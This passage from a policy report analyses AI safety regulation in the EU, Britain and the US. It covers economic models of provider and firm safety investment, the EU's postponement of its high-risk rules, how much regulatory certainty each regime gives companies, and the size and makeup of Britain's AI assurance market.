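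n* = max(1, min(n_s, n_b))

n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

The first level, n_s, applies when firms also do some training, and n_b applies when the provider does all of it. Both are lower if the provider charges by use.

Suppose a regulator requires every firm's product to reach a safety level k₀. If k₀ is no higher than k_m, nothing changes, because the firms would reach k_m anyway. If k₀ is higher, the firms do more training. The provider never does less, and it does more only if it was already doing all the training.

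In an example with 40 firms, k_m = 5, ρ = ½, φ = ½, β = 1 and equal prices for training, the provider chooses a level of about 40. This gives every product a safety level of 6.3, and the firms add nothing. If a rule requires the firms' products to reach a safety level of at least 8, the provider raises its level to 64, which is enough for all of them to comply. A rule for the firms can therefore lead the provider to do more safety work, but only in this special case.

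### Why the two predictions differ

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's cost formula and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest that the specialist's behaviour without any rule matters most. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety and, if the developer does less, makes up the loss only when a rule forces it to. Tsoy's firms aim for a fixed total and always make up the loss, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

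The timing of the bargaining also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the companies fix their shares before anyone invests, so a developer that invests nothing still receives its full share. In Tsoy's paper, the provider negotiates after training its model, and firms pay less for a model that needs more work.

Tsoy's assumptions seem reasonable for routine faults, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice, because a firm can buy more training examples at a steady price. Tsoy limits the analysis to such faults and excludes catastrophic risks. The assumption of steeply rising costs fits deeper flaws better. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses from earlier in the supply chain. If a bank wants to remove a hidden flaw from someone else's model, the work may soon become very expensive. Weak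 rules for users are therefore more likely to backfire for dangerous abilities in frontier models than for ordinary chatbot errors.

The papers' assumptions about contracts also affect their predictions about legal liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, in which a party that bears none of the losses will invest too little in preventing them. On that view, British law should move some liability from the accountancy firm to the developer. Tsoy finds that dividing the same liability differently has no effect, because the provider raises its fees to cover its new share. In Tsoy's model, liability increases safety work only if total liability grows and training can prevent most of the accidents. This result depends on the two companies negotiating over safety as well as price. A small accountancy firm that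 buys a finished product cannot negotiate over safety, so Shavell's conclusion seems more realistic in that case.

### Moving safety work without adding to it

If the provider must meet a minimum, n₀, it chooses n* = max(n₀, min(n_s, n_b)). Firms still choose k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), so they do less when the provider does more.

In an example with eight firms, k_m = 5, ρ = ½, φ = ½ and a price of 1 per training example, the provider chooses n = 4 when there is no rule. This contributes √4 = 2 to safety, and each firm adds 3 to reach a safety level of 5.

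| Minimum for the provider | Each firm adds | Final safety | Provider spends | Eight firms spend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (provider chooses 4) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 36 | 0 | 6 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Only a minimum above 25 makes the products safer. Lower minimums move work from the firms to the provider. They also reduce total spending through greater efficiency, because the provider trains the model once for all eight firms, which would otherwise repeat much of the same work. The provider would still oppose the rule, because a minimum of 9 raises its training costs by 5 and its fee income by only 4, while the firms together gain 4.

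Now suppose that the provider is in San Francisco and the eight firms are in London. If Britain required a level of 9 for every model sold there, safety spending would rise from 3 to 8 in San Francisco and fall from 24 to 16 in London. Officials could report that safety jobs had grown in California and declined in Britain, even though customers would have the same products as before.

If Britain instead required the firms' products to reach a safety level of 7, each firm would add 5, and spending in London would rise from 24 to 40. The provider would do no more than before. A country with many users of AI and few developers would therefore gain more domestic safety work by regulating the users, as long as the firms did the work at home.

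The rule for firms may not be the cheapest way to make products safer. It brings total spending to 43. Requiring 49 from the provider and nothing from the firms would reach the same safety level for 48, while combining a minimum of 16 for the provider with a minimum of 7 for the products would cost 39. Both models therefore support spreading the duties along the supply chain, although a government that wanted the jobs at home might prefer to put all the duties on its own firms.

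Public money can also move the work. If the government paid half the firms' training costs, the firms would aim for a safety level of about 7.1 (with β = 1). The provider would stop its safety training, because firms would pay less for work they could do cheaply themselves. All the work would be in London and products would be safer, but taxpayers would bear half the cost. A subsidy for the provider would only move work to San Francisco, as long as the firms were still doing some training. British regulators already subsidise firms on a smaller scale by giving them free data and computing power.

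### What neither model includes

Both papers assume that safer products earn companies more money. Laufer and colleagues give every unit of safety a price, and firms in Tsoy's model lose money after accidents. Neither paper includes buyers who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, a problem that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes for frontier models. If safety earned nothing, the developer in Laufer and colleagues' model would do no safety work without a rule, and a weak rule could not make it do less. So the warning about weak rules applies mainly to markets that already reward safety, where supporters of light regulation say companies need the fewest rules.

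The models also omit outside auditors, who might help such buyers. Tsoy assumes that a regulator can check compliance perfectly at a fixed cost, and Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for any company that falls short. Neither paper can therefore predict how much third-party assurance a law would create, or test Clark and Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets.

Both models also largely leave out rivalry between developers. Tsoy briefly considers several providers and finds that competition lowers their fees without changing their investment, provided that firms cannot switch easily. But these providers compete for customers rather than racing to build the most powerful model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists models that do include a race. In one, by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to invest in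 safety. A weak rule might do more good in such a race than in either of the two models here, because it would stop a developer from gaining time by dropping below the minimum.

A company in these models can leave the market, but it cannot move to another country and keep selling. In the first example, setting the specialist's minimum above 2 would make the product unprofitable, and both companies would give up. Neither paper can show whether a much lower minimum would be enough to make them relocate, so neither tests the argument about regulatory arbitrage.

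Finally, companies in both models know the rule before they invest, and it never changes. British developers face a rule that may change. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A company that expects a stricter rule may start its safety work early to avoid a rush later, or wait so as not to pay for tests that will not count under the final rule.

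## Which regime has given companies the most certainty

Supporters of light rules and supporters of binding duties both say their approach gives companies clarity. To plan its safety work, a company has to predict what the rules will require, when they will apply, and how it can show that it has complied. A regime may make some of these easy to predict and others hard. For example, the maker of a hiring tool may know that it must test for bias but not which test would satisfy a regulator. If the test is settled but the start date is not, an auditor can't predict what year companies will have to start buying it.

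### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It gave makers of stand-alone high-risk systems two years to prepare, and makers of AI in regulated products three years. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and the second from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

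The main cause was that the harmonised standards were unfinished. The Act requires suitable accuracy and robustness, and a standard would specify how to measure them and what to document. Cooley, a law firm, describes "genuine legal uncertainty" about how companies could demonstrate conformity without one. A company could still have devised its own tests and defended them to a regulator, but it would have had no presumption of conformity and might have had to repeat the work once the standards appeared.

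Many of the institutions needed to apply the Act were also missing. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. The first delay contributes to the second, because a national authority has to designate an assessment body before that body can issue certificates under the Act. If the EU had kept the August 2026 date, some makers of face recognition software might have needed an outside assessment that nobody was yet authorised to give.

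Companies were also unsure which systems the rules covered. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* lists, among developments around May 2026, a Commission consultation on draft guidelines for classifying systems as high-risk. A company with a borderline product therefore had only a draft to go by, less than three months before the duties were scheduled to start.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have made the new dates depend on the standards. The duties on stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and those on products after 12 months. December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest possible dates. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, supported the link to standards. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for fixed dates, and legislators adopted the two dates it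 had suggested.

Companies face uncertainty with either a conditional or a fixed start date. A conditional date would have given them the standards before the duties began, but perhaps only six months' warning. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or risk waiting for another postponement.

The Omnibus also changed some of the requirements. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance, unless its failure would endanger people or property. The Act no longer applies directly to most AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission has until August 2027 to decide which of the Act's duties it can limit where product law already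 gives equal protection. A company that makes AI for factory robots or medical scanners therefore has a later deadline but does not yet know exactly what it will have to do.

### What the delay did to companies that had prepared

A maker of hiring software that needed a year to prepare for the August 2026 deadline would have had to start by August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed any delay. Stopping after the proposal would still have been risky, because the old date remained law until late July 2026. A competitor that ignored the deadline and hoped for a postponement would have saved the cost of preparing and broken no rule.

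The competitor may keep that advantage for years, because systems already on sale when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified that selling one unit before then exempts every later unit of the same type and model, so the competitor could launch as late as November 2027. Many software makers will probably lose the exemption quite soon because they change their products often, but the exemption gives them a reason to delay improvements.

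Some of the careful company's spending is still useful. A bias test can help it win customers or defend against a discrimination claim, whatever the AI Act requires. The Omnibus also lets providers use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias before the high-risk duties begin. But documents written for a particular legal procedure are harder to reuse.

Assessors have a different problem, because they must hire staff before they can earn fees. A firm that hired five specialists in time for August 2026, at €100,000 a year each, would spend about €670,000 on their salaries during the 16-month delay. An established medical device assessor could give them other work more easily than a start-up founded to certify face recognition systems.

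The Omnibus lets assessors apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, where that product law provides for a single application. It also lets bodies already approved under product law assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. But that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties on products begin, so these bodies will need designation under the AI Act by the time most customers must use them.

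According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Companies that had already done the compliance work would save little, and some of what the others saved would otherwise have gone to sellers of compliance tools and advice. Small businesses that replied to the Commission's call for evidence had asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

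Frontier developers had a much steadier timetable, because the Omnibus did not change their duties. It also kept the August 2026 start of the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to Cooley. Developers can show compliance by relying on a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, although following the code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

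### Britain's missing bill

The five principles of the 2023 white paper have survived a change of governing party and, in summer 2026, a change of prime minister. The older laws that cover most uses of AI have also stayed in force. Frontier developers have had much less certainty, because ministers have repeatedly changed what they say will come next.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised requirements for the developers of the most powerful AI models. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) repeated in November that these would be "binding requirements" on a "handful of companies". No bill to impose them followed. In March 2026 Lord Holmes asked for a single AI bill in place of a "Bill by Bill approach", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026). The next King's Speech, on 13 May, announced 37 bills, none of them on AI, and the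 law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called substantive AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence".

That speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI and other new products in regulatory "sandboxes" while regulators temporarily relaxed existing rules. If a trial succeeded, the government might remove some of those rules permanently, according to Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*. A company in a sandbox would know the terms of its own trial, but companies outside would have a new reason for doubt, since another company's trial could end a requirement they were paying to meet. The government proposed these exemptions for businesses in general two years after promising new duties for a few developers.

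Responsibility for the policy then moved. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that Liz Kendall was still secretary of state for science, innovation and technology on 8 July 2026. By the autumn her department, which had published the white paper and promised the bill, no longer existed, and science and innovation had joined business and trade in a larger department. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was writing from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government policy. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, later set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair.

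A company could read these changes as a sign that AI had become more important to the government, but they also made it harder to know whose statements to rely on. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to MPs that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

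On 19 October the government tabled its AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It left the detail to later regulations and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Frontier developers therefore know that ministers want power over them, but not what ministers would require or by when. In September a parliamentary human rights committee had asked for comprehensive AI legislation. The government's reply, published on 20 November, stressed the role of existing regulators.

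Ten days later Burnham told MPs that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes a national AI law. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He is aiming for the group's summit in November 2027, more than three years after a bill was first promised. But Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and there is no timetable for legislation. Constantin reported that the business secretary has since argued against legislating alone.

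Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, warned that the prime minister's timeline "could shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office. A developer could reasonably plan on no British statute for the next few months, but not for the next three years.

### What British companies understood

For its November 2024 report, DSIT commissioned an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. 44% agreed they felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI systems complied with existing UK rules. Some of the others may have been neutral rather than uncomfortable, but 44% is still low for laws already in force.

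The survey also found that 43% of firms felt they had limited understanding of both the British approach and those of other countries. The EU had already published the full text of the AI Act when this result appeared, so a detailed statute had evidently not yet made matters clear to British firms. All the respondents were in Britain, so the survey cannot show whether German or American managers felt more confident.

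Vague law was part of the problem, but one of the barriers that respondents cited most often was their own limited understanding of AI assurance. They knew the methods that other industries use, and 94% were familiar with performance testing. Only 61% were familiar with conformity assessments and 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies would not learn these methods from a new statute, although it would give them a stronger reason to learn them.

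Britain also had few official ways to prove compliance. DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance, and nobody was checking the quality of the tools on sale. It cited a study by a group of British regulators suggesting that buyers of assurance were increasingly looking to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when choosing products. Because British companies were partly relying on these stricter foreign rules to decide what counted as good evidence, the EU's postponement may have made planning harder for them as well.

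### American orders and their revocation

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe their training plans and security, and share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required such reports every quarter.

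President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, when it was less than 15 months old and the department had not yet made its regulation final. Three days later he signed a replacement order that required officials to review what their predecessors had done under the old one and to write a new AI plan. The plan appeared in July 2025 with three more orders, on data centres, AI exports, and political neutrality in the models the government buys.

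In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. California's frontier AI law took effect on schedule a few weeks later, so developers had to comply with it while knowing that the federal government wanted to get rid of it.

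In June 2026 Trump signed the order on voluntary testing before release, and in September he and six companies agreed on the Accord. His administration had begun by removing federal safety reporting but was now asking for outside auditors. It also made requests that appeared in no published order. One in September ended AISI's early access, and developers could not have predicted it from the federal rules.

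American companies can be fairly sure that this administration won't require a licence to release a model. That helps a company decide whether to launch a product, but it is much less useful to an auditor trying to estimate demand in 2029, when another president takes office.

### Detail, legal force and political stability

The table gives a judgement on each regime's record since 2023, with separate rows where companies in the same place have had very different experiences.

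| | What is required | From when | How to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | Clear | Clear; the EU kept its dates | Fairly clear, through the code of practice |
| EU: high-risk systems | Fairly clear for stand-alone systems, unsettled for products | Poor; the EU moved both dates | Poor until the standards are ready |
| Britain: existing sector law | Stable but often broad | Clear; already in force | Good for medical devices, weaker elsewhere |
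| Britain: frontier models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| US: federal measures | Poor; depends on the president | Poor; often at short notice | Poor |
| US: California's frontier law | Clear | Clear so far, but under federal challenge | Fairly clear; publish a framework and report incidents |

The EU has given frontier developers more certainty than any other regime has, but its record for other companies is weaker. A British bank or employer could rely on the same sector laws throughout, while a company preparing for the EU's high-risk rules had more text to read and less certainty about when they would apply.

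Of the factors that give companies certainty, detail alone contributes the least. The high-risk rules are among the most detailed in the three regimes, and that detail contributed to the delay because each broad technical requirement needed a standard to make it usable. Detail helps companies once they have a recognised way to comply, but until then a longer list of duties can add to their uncertainty.

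Legal force helps mainly because binding law is usually harder to change. The Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree before it could move its deadlines. This took eight months, and companies could follow the debate. But Biden's executive order was also legally binding, and his successor revoked it in a day.

Like the EU's duties on general-purpose models, that order covered models above a computing threshold and dealt with safety testing and security. Developers could plan around the European duties because no single politician could cancel them, whereas the American duties depended on who won the next election. Of the three, political stability therefore seems to contribute most to certainty, and passing a statute is one of the better ways to get it.

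The British survey shows that companies can be unsure how to comply even when a rule is stable. The EU, meanwhile, postponed its high-risk rules when preparations for them fell behind. Legislators now expect the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but the Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all the EU's digital laws, which could lead to further changes. For an investor in a company that audits hiring tools, the best sign would be finished standards well before December 2027. If the standards are late again, companies that waited last time will have good reason to do so again.

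## Where AI assurance firms have located

In November 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country. They employed 12,572 people and contributed £1.01 billion a year in gross value added (roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms). Relative to the size of the economy, this market was larger than those of the United States, Germany and France. Britain has no binding AI law, so this seems to favour light rules by suggesting that assurance firms can thrive without one.

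Frontier Economics produced the estimate under a £159,725 contract that ran from November 2023 to March 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site. Ministers, trade bodies and researchers have since repeated the figures, which cover a much broader group of companies than the word "assurance" suggests.

### What the 524 firms do

| Type of supplier | Firms |
|---|---|
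| Specialised assurance companies | 84 |
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Diversified firms that sell it among other services | 182 |
| Companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house | 33 |

The 84 specialists account for £0.36 billion of the value added, about a third. The rest comes from companies with another main business, the largest group being AI developers. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

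Specialists and developers employ 96% of the assurance workforce. The other 215 firms employ about 500 people, an average of two to three each. If the diversified group includes the big consultancies, those consultancies had hardly entered the market by early 2024.

The 96%, about 12,000 people, is surprisingly large. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) put all AI jobs in Britain at 64,539 in 2023 and 86,139 in 2024, so between a seventh and a fifth of them would have been in assurance. The two studies define their sectors differently, so the comparison is rough. But either British AI companies do far more testing than most people suppose, or the count includes staff who spend much of their time on other work.

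DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says the same 2024 analysis identified "161 UK-based assurance firms", although the minister's foreword still gives 524. The lower figure presumably excludes most developers, or foreign companies with British offices, or both. It is probably closer to what an investor would call the assurance industry.

### From 17 specialists to 84

DSIT bases its claim of growth on an earlier study that found only 17 specialists. Much of the apparent rise, almost fivefold in two years, probably comes from a change in what the researchers counted.

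The count of 17 dedicated AI assurance companies comes from DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023), by a different contractor, Perspective Economics. Its partner glass.ai used software to read company websites, language models sorted the companies by activity, and analysts checked the results. This produced a list of 3,170 AI companies. A company counted as "dedicated" only if its main source of revenue was its own AI product, platform, hardware or technical service. Frontier's 84 companies only had to offer assurance as part of their core business, so a consultancy that writes AI policies for banks could be among the 84 without qualifying for the 17.

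The financial figures also make it hard to believe that both studies measured the same kind of company. The 17 companies had revenue of just over £34 million, or £2 million each. The 84 had value added of £360 million, or £4.3 million each. Value added is normally smaller than revenue, so the specialists' total revenue would have had to grow more than tenfold. Most of the 84 are small, and the 2023 study found that small AI companies had negative value added on average because they spend so much on development.

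Frontier's own forecast also implies slower growth. It expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, which works out at some 18% a year. At that rate, 17 firms would have become 24 in two years. The number of AI companies of all kinds grew faster, by 85% between 2022 and 2024, but even that rate would have turned 17 specialists into only 31.

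Some of the growth is real. Eleven of the original 17 companies date from 2017 or later, and DSIT saw signs of growth at 80% of the specialists in 2024. But counts based on what companies publish about themselves can also rise when companies change their marketing. By 2024 so many business websites mentioned AI that Perspective Economics tightened its criteria for including a company. A similar exercise by Frontier and glass.ai for the Open Data Institute (2021) found 890 "data assurance" firms with 30,000 staff, according to an earlier UK government plan for the assurance market. Many of those firms could have relabelled the same work as AI assurance a few years later.

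There is no comparable newer count. A January 2026 study of the defence market and *One year on* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, both rely on the 2024 figures. The closest recent evidence covers firms that protect AI systems against attack. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports 66 such providers in its 2025 study and 111 in its 2026 study, while the number of software security providers rose by only 19%. AI security is a related field, and its growth makes it likely that assurance has grown too.

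In September 2025 DSIT said the UK's AI assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the government removed barriers to AI adoption. This is almost three times the earlier projection, though both use the same starting estimate. Reaching it would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

### The comparison with other countries

DSIT ranked countries by the size of their assurance market relative to their GDP in 2023. The American economy was about eight times as large as Britain's that year, so the American assurance market could have been seven times as large as the British one and still have ranked lower.

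Vocabulary may also raise Britain's count of AI assurance firms. DSIT notes that the British government uses the term "AI assurance", while the American standards agency uses "AI risk management". A German engineer who tests the software in a factory robot may do the same work as an AI auditor in London but call it product safety. Counts based on how firms describe themselves will tend to be higher in the country whose government promotes the term.

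The timing is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the ranking to defend light rules, because none of the four countries had a general AI statute in force during the research. Frontier's contract ended in March 2024, and the AI Act did not come into force until that August. The ranking therefore cannot show how a light regime performs against a strict one. At most, it shows that Britain had an early lead. DSIT expected to build on that lead because of the country's venture capital and its strength in financial, business and professional services, none of which depends on light AI rules.

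The location of suppliers within Britain fits that explanation, as between 47% and 69% of them are in London, close to the banks and law firms. Interviewees for the 2023 study said foreign AI companies set up in Britain because of the language, the time zone, universities, other companies' headquarters, business support, the tax system and the courts. They did not list AI regulation as a reason. However, people consulted for the same study praised Britain's "credible yet still pro-innovation" work on assurance, and some thought it attracted AI companies with a long-term outlook.

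### Who buys assurance

Most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation, according to the economic analysis behind DSIT's 2024 report. This is the strongest evidence in the data for light rules, because a company with a brand to protect has a financial reason to avoid releasing a racist chatbot even if no law requires it to. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) is a discussion paper on turning assurance into a profession. The institute thinks that customers' trust and investors' fear of costly failures could lead companies to adopt assurance voluntarily, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*.

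But concern for reputation leads companies to pay mainly for tests of harms that people notice. The business leaders DSIT interviewed worried mostly about physical, economic and psychological harm, and the public also focused on a narrow set of risks. DSIT concluded that consumers' choices don't clearly show companies which other risks matter. Job applicants usually never find out that a hiring tool rejected them unfairly, so an employer may use a biased tool for years without damaging its reputation.

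The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. These industries have some of the strictest rules in Britain, and many of their companies had risk departments long before they bought AI. Managers in the self-driving car industry knew about assurance from vehicle safety testing. So although Britain has no AI statute, a good part of the demand may come from binding British law on medicines, banks and vehicles. In an industry consultation summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, participants named regulatory compliance as a key reason for assurance, alongside customer trust and company reputation.

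The state is another customer. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, reports that government bodies buy outside assurance when they lack skills or resources, or want an independent check on a vendor's claims. The police, for example, hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and NPL subcontracted a private company. An intelligence agency with strong engineers did nearly all such work itself. Secrecy also narrows the market, because police forces cannot describe sensitive needs to every supplier and so tend to go back to the same few vetted companies.

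techUK adds that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they put money into a company, that insurers consider it in deciding what to cover, and that purchasing departments write AI governance into contracts. Its members include companies that sell assurance, and it does not say how much spending this brings. If it is right, private contracts could do some of the work of a mandate.

Even so, DSIT estimated that suppliers' turnover was £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion below possible spending. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* explains that developers hesitate to show outsiders their models and that many have their own testers. Armilla, which sells AI assurance and insurance, puts regulation first among the policies that would increase demand.

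### How foreign laws support British suppliers

The finding that British buyers increasingly look to the AI Act and New York's bias-audit law comes from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, or DRCF, a group of four British regulators that interviewed assurance providers. A foreign law can bring a London assurance firm business in three ways:

- A British company sells AI abroad, has to comply with the foreign law, and hires help at home.
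- A foreign company hires the London firm directly.
- A British company that the law does not cover uses it as a checklist, because Britain has nothing as specific.

In the first two cases, the foreign law creates demand that would not otherwise exist. In the third, it may only change what the customer asks for. A bank worried about its reputation would have bought some kind of test anyway, and the AI Act affects which documents it requests. The DRCF finding does not separate the three cases, so it is impossible to say how much of the £1.01 billion depends on rules made in Brussels or New York.

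The first route could be large. In the 2023 survey of 250 British AI businesses, 51% exported, and the EU was the most common market, ahead of the United States. People consulted for that study expected the AI Act to create significant opportunities for British assurance companies. The third route includes the government itself, which drew on the AI Act, an international standard and an American framework to create AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool for British companies.

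Holistic AI, a London company founded in 2020, has sold bias audits for New York's law and software for managing compliance with the AI Act. New York requires an independent auditor but not a local one, so a British company can do the work from London. In the EU, a provider that assesses its own high-risk system can buy advice and testing from anywhere, but a notified body normally has to be a legal entity in a member state.

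When Britain left the EU, certificates from British bodies stopped counting in the European market, so the British Standards Institution (BSI) now certifies medical devices for the EU through a Dutch subsidiary. BSI still earns the fees, but part of the work and the legal responsibility have moved to the Netherlands. The AI Act could have the same effect on British firms that want to certify face recognition systems, unless the EU agrees to recognise bodies in Britain.

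Advai, another British company founded in 2020, attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. One of its founders spent over a decade working for the British government on defence and security, and techUK describes the company as part of the country's AI security landscape. British public bodies seem a more natural market for it than foreign compliance departments.

### Suppliers in Europe and the United States

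| Supplier | Headquarters | Dates from | AI assurance work |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | London | 1901 | Certification; tests of algorithms and datasets |
| Holistic AI | London | 2020 | Governance software and bias audits |
| TÜV SÜD | Munich | 1866 | Testing and certification of products that contain AI |
| DEKRA | Stuttgart | 1925 | Testing and certification of products that contain AI |
| Giskard | Paris | 2021 | Software for testing models |
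| LatticeFlow AI | Zurich | 2020 | Technical assessment of models |
| Credo AI | California | 2020 | Governance and compliance software |
| BABL AI | Iowa | 2018 | Audits, including of hiring tools |

Europe's advantage is its long-established testing companies. TÜV SÜD and DEKRA are already notified bodies for medical devices, with laboratories, inspectors and customers who have to return. Like BSI, they can sustain themselves until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. In 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, several of the German TÜV companies set up a joint venture in Berlin, TÜV AI.Lab, to develop ways of testing AI. Supporters of binding duties would expect this sort of investment before a law takes effect.

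A count like Frontier's may miss AI assurance work that grows inside existing companies. If a testing company moves ten engineers from machinery to AI, the number of assurance firms stays the same. Britain may therefore lead in new specialist firms while Germany has more capacity to inspect and certify products.

The start-ups in the table fit no single explanation. Holistic AI, LatticeFlow and Credo AI were all founded in 2020, under British, Swiss and American law respectively. More companies were starting to use AI, which would have encouraged all three. But the European Commission had announced its plans for AI legislation that February, which may also have influenced them. Working from Switzerland, outside the EU, LatticeFlow later helped to build a tool that tests language models against the AI Act's requirements. BABL AI, based in Iowa, audits hiring tools under New York's law.

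American start-ups have the easiest access to capital. Credo AI had raised about $41 million by July 2024, although no federal law in the United States required its product. The 17 British specialists in the 2023 study had together raised £18 million (roughly $22 million) since 2016. LatticeFlow raised $12 million in one round in 2022. The dates differ, and companies that survive long enough to become well known are a poor sample. But regulation does not easily explain the gap between Credo AI and the British firms, since both countries had light rules. American investors and large corporate customers are a more likely reason.

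### Britain's attempt to build a market without a mandate

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* gives four reasons why the British market was below its potential: buyers cannot judge quality, some of the benefits go to people who do not pay for assurance, the future of AI is uncertain, and companies fail to coordinate. The government's response, the roadmap to trusted third-party assurance, was due by the end of 2024 and appeared in September 2025.

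DSIT considered three ways to help buyers recognise good assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying processes such as bias audits, and having the national accreditation service assess whole firms. It chose to start with individuals. Certifying processes can be slow and expensive, and DSIT pointed to a cyber security scheme that typically took six months to a year and put many firms off. It also feared that certificates would suggest agreement about methods where none existed. It thought the market was too young and too varied for accreditation.

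Because of this caution, buyers who cannot tell good tools from bad will have to wait some years for an official sign of quality. According to DSIT, no accredited organisation issues any of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills, and up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Karner and colleagues recommend certification schemes for assurance providers, at least in defence and security, where the consequences of a bad test are severe.

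A consortium under BCS, the professional body for IT, is laying the groundwork for an AI assurance profession. It launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Its first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assessors need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). All three were still in progress in late September, and a certificate for AI auditors would come after them.

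The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Most of the money may already have gone to one public laboratory, NPL. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement there, which NPL calls "a cornerstone" of the fund and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes as part of it. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before VAT. DSIT awarded the contract, which runs for four years from April 2026, without a competition.

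If all of that comes out of the fund, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else. But techUK's September event was to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so the government may have found more money, or the centre may pass some on. Private firms were still waiting months after the promised date. They could benefit indirectly, because the centre will help companies validate new assurance products, and common measurements would let buyers compare suppliers' results.

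These measures could help buyers judge quality and help companies coordinate. But certifying auditors would not give employers more reason to hire them if those employers gain nothing from finding out that a hiring tool is unfair.

The government could reach some of those companies through procurement, without a new statute. In 2024 DSIT said it wanted to write AI Management Essentials into government procurement in the medium term, which would give companies that sell to the state a commercial reason to check their systems. However, AI Management Essentials is a self-assessment, so it would not by itself require them to hire anyone.

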